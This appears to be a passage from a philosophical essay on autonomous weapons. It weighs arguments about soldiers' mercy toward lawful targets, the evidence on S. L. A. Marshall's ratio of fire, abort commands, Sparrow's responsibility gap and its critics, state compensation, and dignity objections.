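Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* discusses soldiers who could lawfully have killed an enemy but didn't. The enemies, whom philosophers call the *naked soldiers*, were bathing, smoking a cigarette, enjoying the sun or otherwise looking harmless. George Orwell told one of these stories about his own service in the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but said he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at Fascists, and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'".

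The man was a combatant, probably carrying a message, and he had not surrendered. Nothing in the laws of war protected him. A perfectly accurate weapon with instructions to attack enemy combatants would have shot him.

The lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky draw a legal point from these stories. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to, so in practice armies kill fewer people than the law allows. Autonomous weapons might attack every lawful target they find. The late Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, similarly wrote that these weapons would leave no room for moments of "it's lawful, but it's awful".

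This is a good reason to worry about how commanders would instruct such weapons. It doesn't show that the weapons must behave this way, since a commander can tell one to attack only tanks that are moving towards a certain bridge.

Shany and Shereshevsky also make the more ambitious claim that choice itself matters most, whatever the motive, including "sheer whim". As long as a human holds the gun, the person in its sights can hope for a different outcome. With an autonomous weapon, they argue, the outcome is fixed in advance, which offends human dignity.

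The chance to refuse matters because a soldier may have a reason to spare someone, not because the outcome is uncertain. Suppose engineers added a random number generator that made the weapon spare one target in fifty. The enemy could then hope, and nobody could predict how any encounter would end. That would be good for the people it spared, but it would not replace what Orwell did. Orwell spared the man because he saw him as a fellow creature. Leveringhaus's version of the argument, which appeals to pity, empathy and mercy, fits the story better.

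### Do soldiers really hold their fire?

The best-known evidence for the first step is S. L. A. Marshall's claim, which Sharkey cites, that no more than a fifth of American riflemen fired their weapons in combat. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall argued that a normal person has an inner resistance to killing and will avoid it if possible. He said he learned this by interviewing infantry companies soon after they had fought.

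Historians have found little to support the figures. Roger Spiller, quoted by the History News Network, concluded that Marshall's systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, a former lieutenant who escorted Marshall to several group interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall asking open-ended questions about what the men had seen and done, and taking only occasional, cryptic notes. The subject of firing came up incidentally. Chambers concludes that Marshall's ratio was probably a guess.

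One of Marshall's defenders, a wartime colleague, insisted that the two of them had discussed how many men fired, and that a large share of American soldiers were not aggressive. But in the letter making these claims, which appears in American Heritage's *US Infantrymen Under Fire*, the colleague attributed the statistics to Marshall alone.

*S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) compares Marshall's claims with Canadian records from the same war. Canadian officers often complained that their infantry fired too much, and hardly ever that it fired too little. British and Canadian teams studied how soldiers used their weapons in more than a hundred rifle companies, and don't seem to have noticed any widespread failure to fire. In his memoir, Marshall describes nervous American troops on Makin Island in 1943 firing at anything that moved. He chose not to report this at the time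 because he already believed that too little firing was the more serious problem.

Engen also asks what the figures would mean if they were right. Marshall had time to interview most companies only once, so he couldn't know whether the same men held back in every battle or different men each time. They might have held back because they were frightened, exhausted or unable to see anyone to shoot at. Canadian training told riflemen to wait until the enemy was close, since firing early wasted ammunition and gave away their position. In quiet sectors, the two sides sometimes left each other alone because the men didn't want to die for nothing.

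The muskets from Gettysburg raise the same problem. *Mystery of the 27,574 muskets collected at Gettysburg* (Hely, 2025) quotes the sociologist Randall Collins, who says that half of the loaded muskets contained two or more rounds. Multiple rounds are better evidence than a single round because they suggest that the owner kept loading without firing. But a terrified man might do that by mistake, or fail to notice in the noise that his last shot had misfired.

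Leveringhaus's argument needs only cases in which someone could have killed a lawful target and decided against it for a moral reason. It doesn't depend on Marshall's theory being right. If anything, the theory suits the argument badly, because a soldier who cannot fire isn't choosing to hold fire.

Drone Wars UK's *Book review* of Scharre's *Army of None* retells a case from Afghanistan in 2004, when Scharre was on patrol as a US Army Ranger. A girl of five or six, herding goats, circled his team while reporting their position to Taliban fighters by radio. Scharre says the laws of war treated her as taking part in the fighting and allowed the team to shoot her, but they didn't.

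Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often soldiers spare lawful targets. If they spare one in ten, replacing them with robots would lead to many more deaths, but the increase would be small if they spare one in ten thousand. Armies have also treated failure to fire as a fault to correct. Marshall's claims helped bring about changes in American infantry training meant to get more men to shoot, and some of his followers say that the right conditioning can raise the proportion who do to nearly 100%. An army that succeeded in this would remove much of what Leveringhaus values, even without using robots.

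### Why spare someone you may kill?

Leveringhaus considers three challenges to his argument. The first is that enemy combatants have no moral claim against being killed, so a weapon that never spares them does not wrong them.

Leveringhaus accepts that it violates no right but answers that "rights do not always tell the whole moral story". A creditor has a right to demand payment from a man who has just lost his job, but it may be better not to. Combatants who have done nothing in particular to deserve death often die merely because they were in the wrong place, so many killings can be both permissible and regrettable.

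This reply also protects Leveringhaus from a criticism that troubles other opponents of autonomous weapons. *No Right To Mercy* (Zając 2020) criticises arguments that rely on moral rights of combatants beyond those in the existing law of war. He can agree that nobody has a right to mercy, since mercy is usually something we give to people who can't demand it.

A more awkward problem is that a soldier who spares an enemy may be passing the risk to other soldiers or to civilians. The girl with the radio was telling armed men where to find Scharre's team, and Orwell's runner may have been carrying an order that got some of Orwell's friends killed. That doesn't make sparing people wrong, and the risk is often tiny. But some refusals to kill are mistakes, so the value of being able to refuse depends partly on how well soldiers use that ability.

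Heller (2023) makes this point against arguments from compassion in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He says that anyone who counts the times when human feeling saves a life must also count the times when soldiers show no compassion and deliberately kill civilians.

### High-altitude bombing

The second challenge is that the argument comes too late, because older weapons have already removed most of the chance to reconsider. Leveringhaus gives the example of NATO pilots over Kosovo, who received coordinates, released their bombs from about 15,000 feet and flew home. They never saw the people they were attacking, so they could not have noticed a man holding up his trousers.

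Leveringhaus replies that the pilot still has to decide to push the button, while an out-of-the-loop weapon removes human agency once someone has deployed it. But he concedes that if weapons like the pilot's leave very little opportunity to reconsider, then autonomous weapons are less unusual than their critics suppose, and many established weapons are morally worse than people assume. He says the same of on-the-loop weapons whose operators have almost no real chance to override them.

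The concession is more convincing than the reply. A pilot with a list of coordinates can refuse to bomb, but the commander in the valley can also refuse to release the weapon, and neither can see the individuals who will die. The pilot does decide minutes before the deaths and about one particular place, so a radio message that refugees have just arrived there can still make a difference. But these advantages are smaller than the difference between having human agency and having none.

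In the same war, the F-15E crew steered their missile away from a church because of what its camera showed them. A pilot dropping bombs on coordinates could refuse only without knowing what the bombs would hit. Replacing that pilot with a machine would lose much less than replacing the F-15E crew, so height alone doesn't determine how much is lost.

### How much the loss can weigh

The third challenge follows from Leveringhaus's own answer to the first. If sparing enemy combatants is good but not obligatory, other goods can outweigh it, and saving many lives is an obvious candidate.

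Suppose that human soldiers encounter 1,000 lawful targets, spare ten of them out of mercy, and kill thirty civilians by mistake. On the same missions, an autonomous weapon would spare none of the targets but kill only five civilians. With the weapon, ten more targets and twenty-five fewer civilians would die. These numbers are invented, but if they were accurate, it would be hard to tell the families of those twenty-five civilians that the soldiers' freedom to show mercy mattered more.

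Leveringhaus accepts that trade-offs of this kind may be permissible. He notes that this makes his argument weaker than objections from human dignity, whose defenders usually hold that no amount of good consequences can justify violating dignity. He concludes that replacing human agency is a loss, that only large humanitarian gains can justify it, and that those who want to use the weapons must prove that those gains exist.

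*The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) criticises Leveringhaus, among other scholars, for rejecting comparisons between humans and machines. That is unfair to his 2022 chapter, which depends on such a comparison to decide whether a particular weapon meets the required standard. A fairer criticism is that he never says how high that standard is. In his invented example, the weapon reduces total deaths by fifteen. If that is enough, the argument from agency has changed nothing, and if it isn't, we need to know how many deaths the soldiers' ability to refuse is worth. Shany and Shereshevsky have the same difficulty, since they too say that their argument raises the standard and that a dramatic reduction in suffering might meet it.

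### Abort commands, time limits and merciful software

If the trouble is that nobody can change their mind, one remedy is the human override that Leveringhaus and Giacca recommend.

How far an abort command restores the chance to refuse or reconsider depends on what the person using it can see. Suppose the commander can recall the weapon from the valley but can't see what it is doing. If the enemy agrees to a ceasefire, the commander can call the weapon back, which is a valuable chance to reconsider the mission. But the commander can't spare one man because of something about him without knowing that he is there. That would require someone to watch each target before the weapon attacks it, over a working link and with enough time to think and override the attack.

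Even a good abort command reverses the effect of hesitation. Orwell could spare the running man by doing nothing. An operator on the loop who feels the same reluctance has to abort before the weapon fires, and if he or she hesitates too long, the man dies. People who are unsure often do nothing, so a weapon that needs permission to fire will probably kill fewer people than one that fires unless someone stops it.

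Time limits do less to preserve the chance to refuse. A weapon that shuts down after ten minutes can't attack anyone because of a decision made last week, and the commander's information will still be fairly recent. But during those ten minutes, nobody can decide to spare a target. When the time runs out, the commander has to decide again whether to send the weapon out. A border gun that needed a new authorisation every hour would give its owners twenty-four chances a day to refuse, compared with one chance in nine years for a gun that somebody switched on and forgot.

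Programmers could also try to make the software merciful by adding a rule against attacking anyone who is bathing or half-dressed. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that could hold back like this would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. Such a rule would save lives. The enemy could exploit it by sending out messengers half-dressed, and the next sympathetic case would probably be one that no programmer had foreseen, but soldiers also show mercy inconsistently.

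In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel examines weapons that would refuse unlawful orders, such as an order to attack a target with too many civilians nearby. He warns that if a weapon blocks an unlawful attack, the person who ordered the attack still hasn't obeyed the law. That person's agency has shrunk, and the result is neither compliance nor violation but "some third thing". He is right that the commander deserves no credit for the refusal. But most of the civilians would surely accept being saved this way, since they survive just as they would have if the commander had reconsidered.

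### Deciding in advance

So far, the argument has assumed that a decision is better when someone can revise it on the spot. Francis and Karhu (2023) give reasons to doubt this in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*. They argue against what they call the *Reduction to Acts Thesis*, the claim that it is permissible to program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. They think that we may sometimes program a machine to do what would be wrong for a human to do.

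Their first reason is that people can learn how a machine will behave and change their own behaviour. They imagine a police force that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots, programmed to respond to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force that will probably kill the hostages along with the kidnappers. If the police make this public and would-be kidnappers believe it, there may never be another kidnapping, so programming the robots this way may be permissible. Yet it would be wrong for a police officer facing a real kidnapping to order such an attack.

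The second reason concerns what the programmer doesn't know. In one example, three unconscious patients have the same disease. Ali has blood type A, Bianca has type B and Annabelle has type AB. The disease will soon enter stage A, B or AB, with equal probability, and the stage will be the same in all three. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug kills the patient who would otherwise have lived and saves the two who would otherwise have died. A medical robot can give the drug to all three patients or to none.

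| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

If a doctor already knows the disease has reached the A stage, giving the drug means killing Ali, who would have been fine, to save the other two. Most people think that is wrong. But suppose someone has to program the robot irreversibly before anyone knows which stage is coming. Programming it to give the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. All three have reason to want this, and Francis and Karhu conclude that it is permissible.

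Francis and Karhu answer the possible objection that the programmer knows the robot will kill *somebody* who would have lived. They split the drug into three drugs that each affect only one patient. While the stage is unknown, a doctor should surely give Ali his drug, since it halves his risk and affects nobody else. The same is true of Bianca's and Annabelle's drugs. Giving all three has the same result as giving the original drug.

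The philosopher Johann Frick would object that every stage of a procedure must be justifiable to each person at the time, including any stage where a machine replaces a human. When the robot gives the drug, it kills an identifiable person, and nobody could justify that to Ali. Francis and Karhu reply that machines aren't moral agents, so there is nothing to justify at that moment. We can ask only whether people were right to program and use the robot.

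Both of Francis and Karhu's examples depend on nobody being able to back out. If the kidnappers suspect that a soft-hearted officer will call off the robots, the threat stops working. If a doctor can switch off the medical robot after learning the stage, and feels bound to save Ali, each patient's risk goes back up to 2/3. Francis and Karhu mostly restrict their claim to cases in which nobody can interfere with the machine later. They also suggest that if people programmed the machine fairly, it might be permissible for them to leave it alone, just as people who have held a fair lottery may stick to the result. In these cases, the chance to reconsider that Leveringhaus wants to preserve makes things worse.

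It is less clear how much of this applies to war. If people know a border gun will fire, they might stay away, but the gun will also shoot a farmer who never heard about it. On the second argument, a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers could lower the risk to every civilian in the valley, so each would have reason to prefer it before anyone knows whom it will hit. The tank crews have no such reason because, unlike Ali, whose chances the drug improves, they get no better odds in exchange for a weapon that will never spare them.

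## Who is responsible when the machine chooses the target

A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds may also attack people who are not lawful targets. A court can try soldiers who do this deliberately. When software selects the victims, it is less clear whom the court should try, or whether anyone deserves to be tried. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held morally responsible.

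### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument that such gaps rule out autonomous weapons comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the minotaur paper. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines that an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine has registered the surrender and kills the soldiers for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because the bombing will frighten other soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

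Sparrow argues that there is nobody we could fairly charge instead.

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can normally take responsibility, and justly bear the blame, for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and the more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
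3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it.
4. The machine is not responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a machine can't suffer in a way that would move us.
5. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the requirement that someone be responsible mainly on respect, an idea he took up again in *Robots and respect* (2016). He argues that if nobody answers for killing our enemies, we are treating them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, which is that courts can't deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow allows for accidents, including some that are nobody's fault. A weapon fails his test only if it is typically impossible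 to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, and he thinks anti-personnel mines also fail.

An army could announce that the commander will take the blame whatever the machine does. Sparrow replies that this would sometimes punish officers for things they could not control. Using the weapon would then be unfair to those officers, but if nobody takes the blame, it is unfair to the people the weapon kills.

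### Which weapons it covers

The argument doesn't apply to remote-controlled weapons. If a Reaper crew bombed the surrendering column, they would be the obvious people to charge, even if they did it from Nevada. Investigators might struggle to divide the blame between the pilot and the officer who gave clearance, but both made a decision about these particular soldiers. Sparrow agrees that requiring human approval for every use of lethal force would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he expects armies to abandon such rules as combat speeds up and enemies jam the control links.

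It also doesn't apply to every robot that replaces a soldier. Sparrow compares the autonomous weapons of his day to long-range artillery. The officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. The weapon in the valley, which matches shapes against a profile of a tank, belongs in the same group because, although it takes over a soldier's decision, it has no reasons of its own for attacking anyone.

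Sparrow is mainly concerned with a machine that is too independent for its commander to answer for but not developed enough to answer for itself. He uses child soldiers to show that something can be in this position. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes decisions that the adults in charge don't control, but can't fairly be punished for them because he doesn't fully understand the morality of killing. Sparrow writes that nobody was responsible when child armies killed civilians in Angola and Liberia. He expects intelligent weapons to reach the same position and stay there.

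The comparison gives him an answer to the dilemma about intervening agents, in which the machine had to be either a physical process or a soldier. But it is hard to believe that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill. A warlord who gives a boy a rifle and sends him into a village seems fully to blame for the people the boy shoots, and his lack of control over the boy makes it worse. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat. The conviction shows that sending out such a fighter can itself be a crime, but it was for what Lubanga did to the children, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for the people they killed.

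Releasing a well-tested weapon might be reasonable, unlike sending a child to fight, which is always wrong. The commander's blame for what the weapon does therefore depends on whether releasing it was reasonable.

Sparrow's reason for excluding the machine, that it cannot be punished, is also doubtful. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. But a murderer who dies in his own explosion was responsible for killing his victims, even though nobody can punish him. A better reason, from Miller (2025), is that AI systems cannot recognise moral reasons as moral reasons. Programmers can give them only substitutes, such as a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms who are not close to anybody else. It makes little sense to blame a machine for ignoring a moral fact if it can only follow such rules.

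### Does every killing need someone to answer for it?

Leveringhaus finds the idea of a responsibility gap powerful but thinks it is relatively easy to debunk. One of his four replies is that killing in war may be permissible even if nobody is responsible for it. Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to Thomas Aquinas judge a killing by the killer's intentions, while others ask whether the person killed was liable to attack. If a man responsible for an unjust attack is about to fire a rocket at a town, the second group may think it permissible to kill him even if nobody can be held responsible for his death.

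This works for targets who are liable, but not for the surrendering soldiers or the civilians whose bus the weapon in the valley mistakes for a tank. Killing them is wrong whether or not anyone is responsible. If the lack of a responsible person matters here, it must be mainly because of what happens afterwards, when nobody explains or apologises and the next commander has less reason to be careful.

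Leveringhaus also points out that people can be responsible for something before anything has gone wrong, as a parent is for a toddler. An officer can be responsible for supervising a weapon in the same way. He doubts that having nobody to blame for past events is enough to create a responsibility gap when somebody has this kind of duty. He concedes that this argument suits on-the-loop weapons better, since nobody supervises an out-of-the-loop weapon once it is on its way.

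Even when nobody could have predicted a weapon's error, people have duties between missions. Suppose a weapon bombs a surrendering column. The officers in charge now know that this can happen, and they ought to ground every weapon of that type until engineers find out why. If they send the weapons out again the next morning and another column dies, those deaths are the officers' fault. An army that takes this duty seriously will not let unexplained killings become typical, and Sparrow's test is about what is typical. The duty also covers a machine that makes a different unforeseeable error each time, because everyone would soon know that it was unpredictable.

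### What the commander controls

Leveringhaus's most persuasive reply concerns the decision to deploy the weapon. The commander can't know at noon that it will attack a bus at five o'clock, but does know that such weapons sometimes do unexpected things. Releasing one therefore imposes a risk on everybody in the valley, and Leveringhaus finds it counterintuitive that a commander who does this would not be responsible for the results.

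Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, develops a similar reply in detail. He grants Sparrow that people are responsible only for what they control, and then asks what the commander controls. On his definition, it is enough for control over an outcome that there is an order the commander can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations,

- the outcome occurs if the commander gives the order, and
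- the outcome does not occur if the commander doesn't give it.

Someone who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound therefore controls whether the compound is bombed. The commander in the valley doesn't control in this way whether tank 7 burns, because in some similar situations the weapon would pick tank 3. But the commander controls whether the weapon puts the tanks at risk. Himmelreich calls the destruction of tank 7 a *particular outcome*. The broader result, in which the weapon goes out and may or may not destroy something, is a *probabilistic outcome*.

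If the weapon attacks the bus, there are three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commander had no control over whether it attacked the bus.
- People are responsible only for what they control.
- The commander is responsible for the attack on the bus.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. Some use a weaker idea of control, and others think we can be responsible for matters of luck. Himmelreich keeps the first two claims and rejects the last. He says that, strictly speaking, the commander is responsible for taking the risk.

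Himmelreich uses a comparison to argue that a commander can be responsible even without controlling which target the machine chooses. A killer has two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. He switches it on and it kills the first. He didn't control which of them died, but he is obviously responsible.

The killer meant harm, but most commanders don't intend to hit a bus, so Himmelreich adds a case with good intentions. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong but still has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being *answerable*. Whether the leader is also to blame depends on further facts, such as what evidence was available and whether the decision was reckless.

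On this account, the commander controls little more than whether to release the weapon, because the only certain result is that it will either destroy something or not. That is still enough to make the commander answerable. In the earlier calculation, the weapon had about a 1.6% chance of destroying the bus, and the commander would have to answer for imposing that risk on the passengers whether or not the bus was destroyed. Many people will feel that a commander whose weapon killed a busload of children has more to answer for than one who was lucky. They probably feel the same about two drivers who both look at their phones when only one of them hits a child, so this puzzle is not specific to robots.

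Himmelreich's answer also meets only part of Sparrow's demand. A dead passenger's sister is entitled to an answer about why the commander sent the weapon into the valley. If she asks why it attacked her brother's bus and not the lorry behind it, the only answer may be a technical one, as it may be with a mortar shell.

### Compensation without blame

Eggert, who suggested the category of autonomising, argues that a gap in blame matters less if we are mainly concerned with helping victims. Compensation, unlike punishment, does not require someone to blame. People can owe it because they caused a harm, because they belong to a group that ought to put it right, or perhaps because they benefited. If a wrongdoer has died, the victims still have a claim, but someone else will have to meet it.

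An army benefits when it protects its own soldiers by sending machines, which seems a good reason for it to pay when those machines kill the wrong people. But Eggert notes that when we ask people to pay because they have benefited, they have usually benefited unjustly. Alternatively, those who use the weapons could accept responsibility in advance, somewhat as people do when they sign a waiver.

Eggert does think that blame has value. Other things being equal, it is better if the people who did wrong put it right. But suppose that, in the earlier example where soldiers kill thirty civilians and a weapon kills five, a court could punish someone for each of the thirty deaths but for none of the five. Insisting on the soldiers would mean twenty-five more deaths just so that someone could be punished. Eggert thinks this puts accountability ahead of people's rights, when accountability matters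 only because those rights do, and the people killed would rather be alive than have someone punished for their deaths.

That is a strong objection to banning the weapons on Sparrow's grounds alone. But it depends on the number of deaths staying the same when nobody fears punishment. If armies test their weapons less carefully because nobody will go to prison, the five deaths could become fifty.

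### Shared blame, missing evidence and true gaps

Arguments about the responsibility gap often conflate several problems. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that because operators, developers and the machine itself share in the decision, nobody can definitively hold any single actor responsible. This doesn't follow. If five men push a car off a cliff knowing that someone is inside, all five are murderers even though none of them did it alone.

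Suppose that the weapon destroys the bus and nobody goes to prison. The reason could be any of these.

| Why nobody goes to prison | Is anyone to blame? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Many people each made a small mistake | Yes, several people | Making someone responsible for checking the whole system |
| Someone made a serious mistake, but no record shows who | Yes | Better logs and investigations |
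| The commander took an unreasonable risk, but the law punishes only intent | Yes | Changing the law |
| Everyone took care, and the error was a known but small risk | No, though the commander must explain the decision | Compensation |
| Everyone took care, and nobody could have foreseen the error | No | Compensation, and grounding the weapon |

Each person bears only a small share of the responsibility in the first row, responsibility is hard to prove in the second, and the law lets a guilty person go in the third. The last two rows are the only ones in which nobody is to blame, and even there it is doubtful that the machine has created a gap. Himmelreich suggests that a gap exists if a machine with limited agency does something for which nobody is responsible, but a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A careful human gunner who mistook the bus for a tank at dusk would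 not be to blame either.

A true gap exists only when a weapon does something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as bombing people who are waving white flags, even though everybody involved took reasonable care. Learning software could produce such a case, like Leveringhaus's robot that comes to treat children as threats. But an army that used the robot among children without knowing what it might learn would usually have been reckless, so someone would be to blame. True gaps are possible but probably much rarer than cases in which several people share the blame or nobody can prove who made the mistake. Himmelreich also admits that his definition covers harm done by animals, and few people think a dog bite raises a deep problem about responsibility.

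### Heller's comparison with human mistakes

Heller makes a similar comparison in law. A soldier does not commit a war crime by attacking a bus that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller argues that the responsibility gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. Because he expects the weapons to misidentify targets less often, he thinks the objection is much weaker.

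Heller is right about honest mistakes, but deliberate crimes are different. If machines replace soldiers who would have murdered prisoners, accidents will replace some killings that a court could have punished. That is still an improvement if fewer prisoners die, but the families of those who do die will not see anyone tried.

The Harvard National Security Journal published two replies in 2025. In one, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo accepts that the law already leaves many mistakes unpunished but denies that this is inevitable. She cites legal scholar Oona Hathaway and journalist Azmat Khan's account of how everyone involved in a strike can feel innocent. The person who prepared the target may feel that the commander forced them to give an unrealistic estimate of civilian casualties, while the commander believes the information was good.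 Bo expects AI to add more layers of this kind.

She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. There are no good statistics on how often human soldiers choose the wrong target, and human and machine errors are hard to separate, since people choose the data that the software learns from. This is a fair criticism of confident predictions that the gap will either shrink or grow.

Bo worries both that no one will be blamed and that the wrong person will be. Research on aviation accidents found that people kept blaming pilots as automated systems took over more of the flying. Courts could likewise blame the officer nearest to an autonomous weapon, even if the fault lay in the training data. Sparrow had the same fear about punishing commanders, and it is a good reason to investigate the whole system before charging anyone.

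In the other reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that programming a weapon is the same as deciding to kill someone in the moment. Heller had pointed to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing whom they may hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers understand what killing is and can take responsibility for it, which an autonomous weapon cannot do. But the commander who releases the weapon also understands what killing is. Their argument rules out holding the machine responsible, which Heller never proposed. Heller answered his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the last article in the exchange.

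### Command responsibility

Courts can sometimes convict commanders of crimes they neither ordered nor committed. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* traces this doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal convicted for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a prosecutor must show that the accused was the superior of the people who committed the crimes, knew or should have known about them, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or repress them.

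The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because, as Spadaro argued, a weapon is not a subordinate. It could still apply to a colonel who knows that a captain is releasing weapons near villages and does nothing, but only if the captain has committed a crime. That may be hard to prove because, according to Zamani, the statute requires intent and knowledge, and judges have refused to extend it to people who merely foresee a risk and accept it. A captain who accepts a small chance of destroying a bus does not intend to destroy it, so the court might have to acquit even if the risk was outrageous and the captain plainly deserved blame.

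Governments could close this gap by making reckless attacks a crime. Zamani reviews other proposals too. The philosopher Luciano Floridi would hold everyone who designs, deploys or supervises such a system collectively liable if they were aware of foreseeable harm. Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer, would train commanders to understand a system's particular limitations, not just that something could go wrong. Commanders could also record beforehand what they intend a weapon to do, so that investigators could check the record afterwards.

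Zamani worries that commanders may understand these weapons too poorly for a court to say that they should have known what would happen. That excuse seems too generous, because an officer who doesn't know how a weapon behaves near civilians has a good reason not to release it near them. Miller holds that politicians and commanders are morally responsible when a weapon they deploy causes unjust harm, if they knew or should have known that it was unpredictable. Filler (2026) says in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the most pressing ethical risk is commanders letting machines become "a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgment". Telling officers that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does would give them that pretext.

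In Miller's own theory, members of a group share responsibility for what they do together. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from the drone's pictures, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for his or her own part and jointly responsible for the death. Armies can create further responsibilities by redesigning people's jobs, for example by making a named analyst answerable for confirming targets. Miller would even allow courts to hold a whole unit criminally liable when many small contributions add up to a terrible result. He doesn't think shared responsibility makes every weapon acceptable, though, and still wants to prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons.

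This theory suits a drone crew better than a long supply chain. Miller counts people as acting jointly only if they share an aim and know they are pursuing it together. Someone paid to draw boxes around vehicles in photographs may not know that the pictures will train a weapon. The theory would not make that person jointly responsible for the bus, which seems right, but the error might then begin with someone outside the group that shares responsibility.

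### When the state pays

Leveringhaus's remaining reply is that states, which fight most wars, are responsible when individuals are hard to blame. His example is Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated the families, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. If a state can compensate families for killings it neither ordered nor wanted, it can also do so for killings by a weapon it chose to deploy.

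Pacholska (2022) notes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that states often compensate victims without admitting that they broke the law. She imagines villagers who flee an attack at night and run towards a foreign army's base, carrying machetes to protect themselves. The base's defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks sentries to check, they confirm that the group looks hostile, and the commander authorises the system to fire. In the other, the system fires without human authorisation.

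Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake like the commander's violates the principle of distinction. Pacholska reports that in 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia treated the principle as depending partly on the attacker's state of mind. If that is correct, the state may not have broken this rule even when a human made the decision. She concludes that the difficulty comes from the existing law on mistakes and has little to do with AI. She suggests treating the actions of future weapons that could change their own rules as the state's own conduct, much as the law treats the acts of state officials.

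Her conclusion seems right for the version with the sentries. When the system fires by itself, though, it is unclear whose honest mistake could excuse the state, because nobody had formed a belief about these villagers. The state might argue that the commander reasonably believed the system was reliable. If a court accepted that, a state could be excused for killing civilians whom none of its soldiers had looked at, and the gap would be wider than it is now.

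*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes a way to assign accountability when it cannot be established in the ordinary ways. One simple version would make states pay for every civilian their autonomous weapons kill by mistake, whether or not anyone was at fault. Families would not have to prove what went wrong in the software, and states would have a financial reason to look for flaws before deploying it.

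## Whether killing must be decided by someone who understands it

Suppose that an army's autonomous weapon attacks only lawful targets, that a named officer answers for every attack, and that no human soldier would have spared the people it kills. Many people would still think it wrong to let a machine pick out and kill a person. They often say that such a death violates human dignity.

Two enemy soldiers, Otto and Max, are guarding ammunition dumps a mile apart. A drone operator in another country sees Otto on her screen, checks that he is a soldier on duty and that no civilians are nearby, and fires a missile at him. The drone above Max has no operator. Its software makes the same checks, selects Max and fires an identical missile. Both men die instantly, without noticing anything. If the attack on Max wronged him and the attack on Otto did not, Otto must have had something that Max lacked,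 and it can't have been a better chance of living or a less painful death.

### Death by algorithm

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) argued that the debate has to consider the right to dignity as well as the right to life. He called death by autonomous weapon, a new way of dying, "death by algorithm". Closer to Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* quotes the passage but denies that a killer without consciousness necessarily violates anyone's dignity.

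Campaigners have a tactical reason to talk about dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* points out that if they object only to the danger to civilians, they imply that it is acceptable for machines to attack soldiers as long as no civilians are harmed. Better sensors might then be enough to answer their objection.

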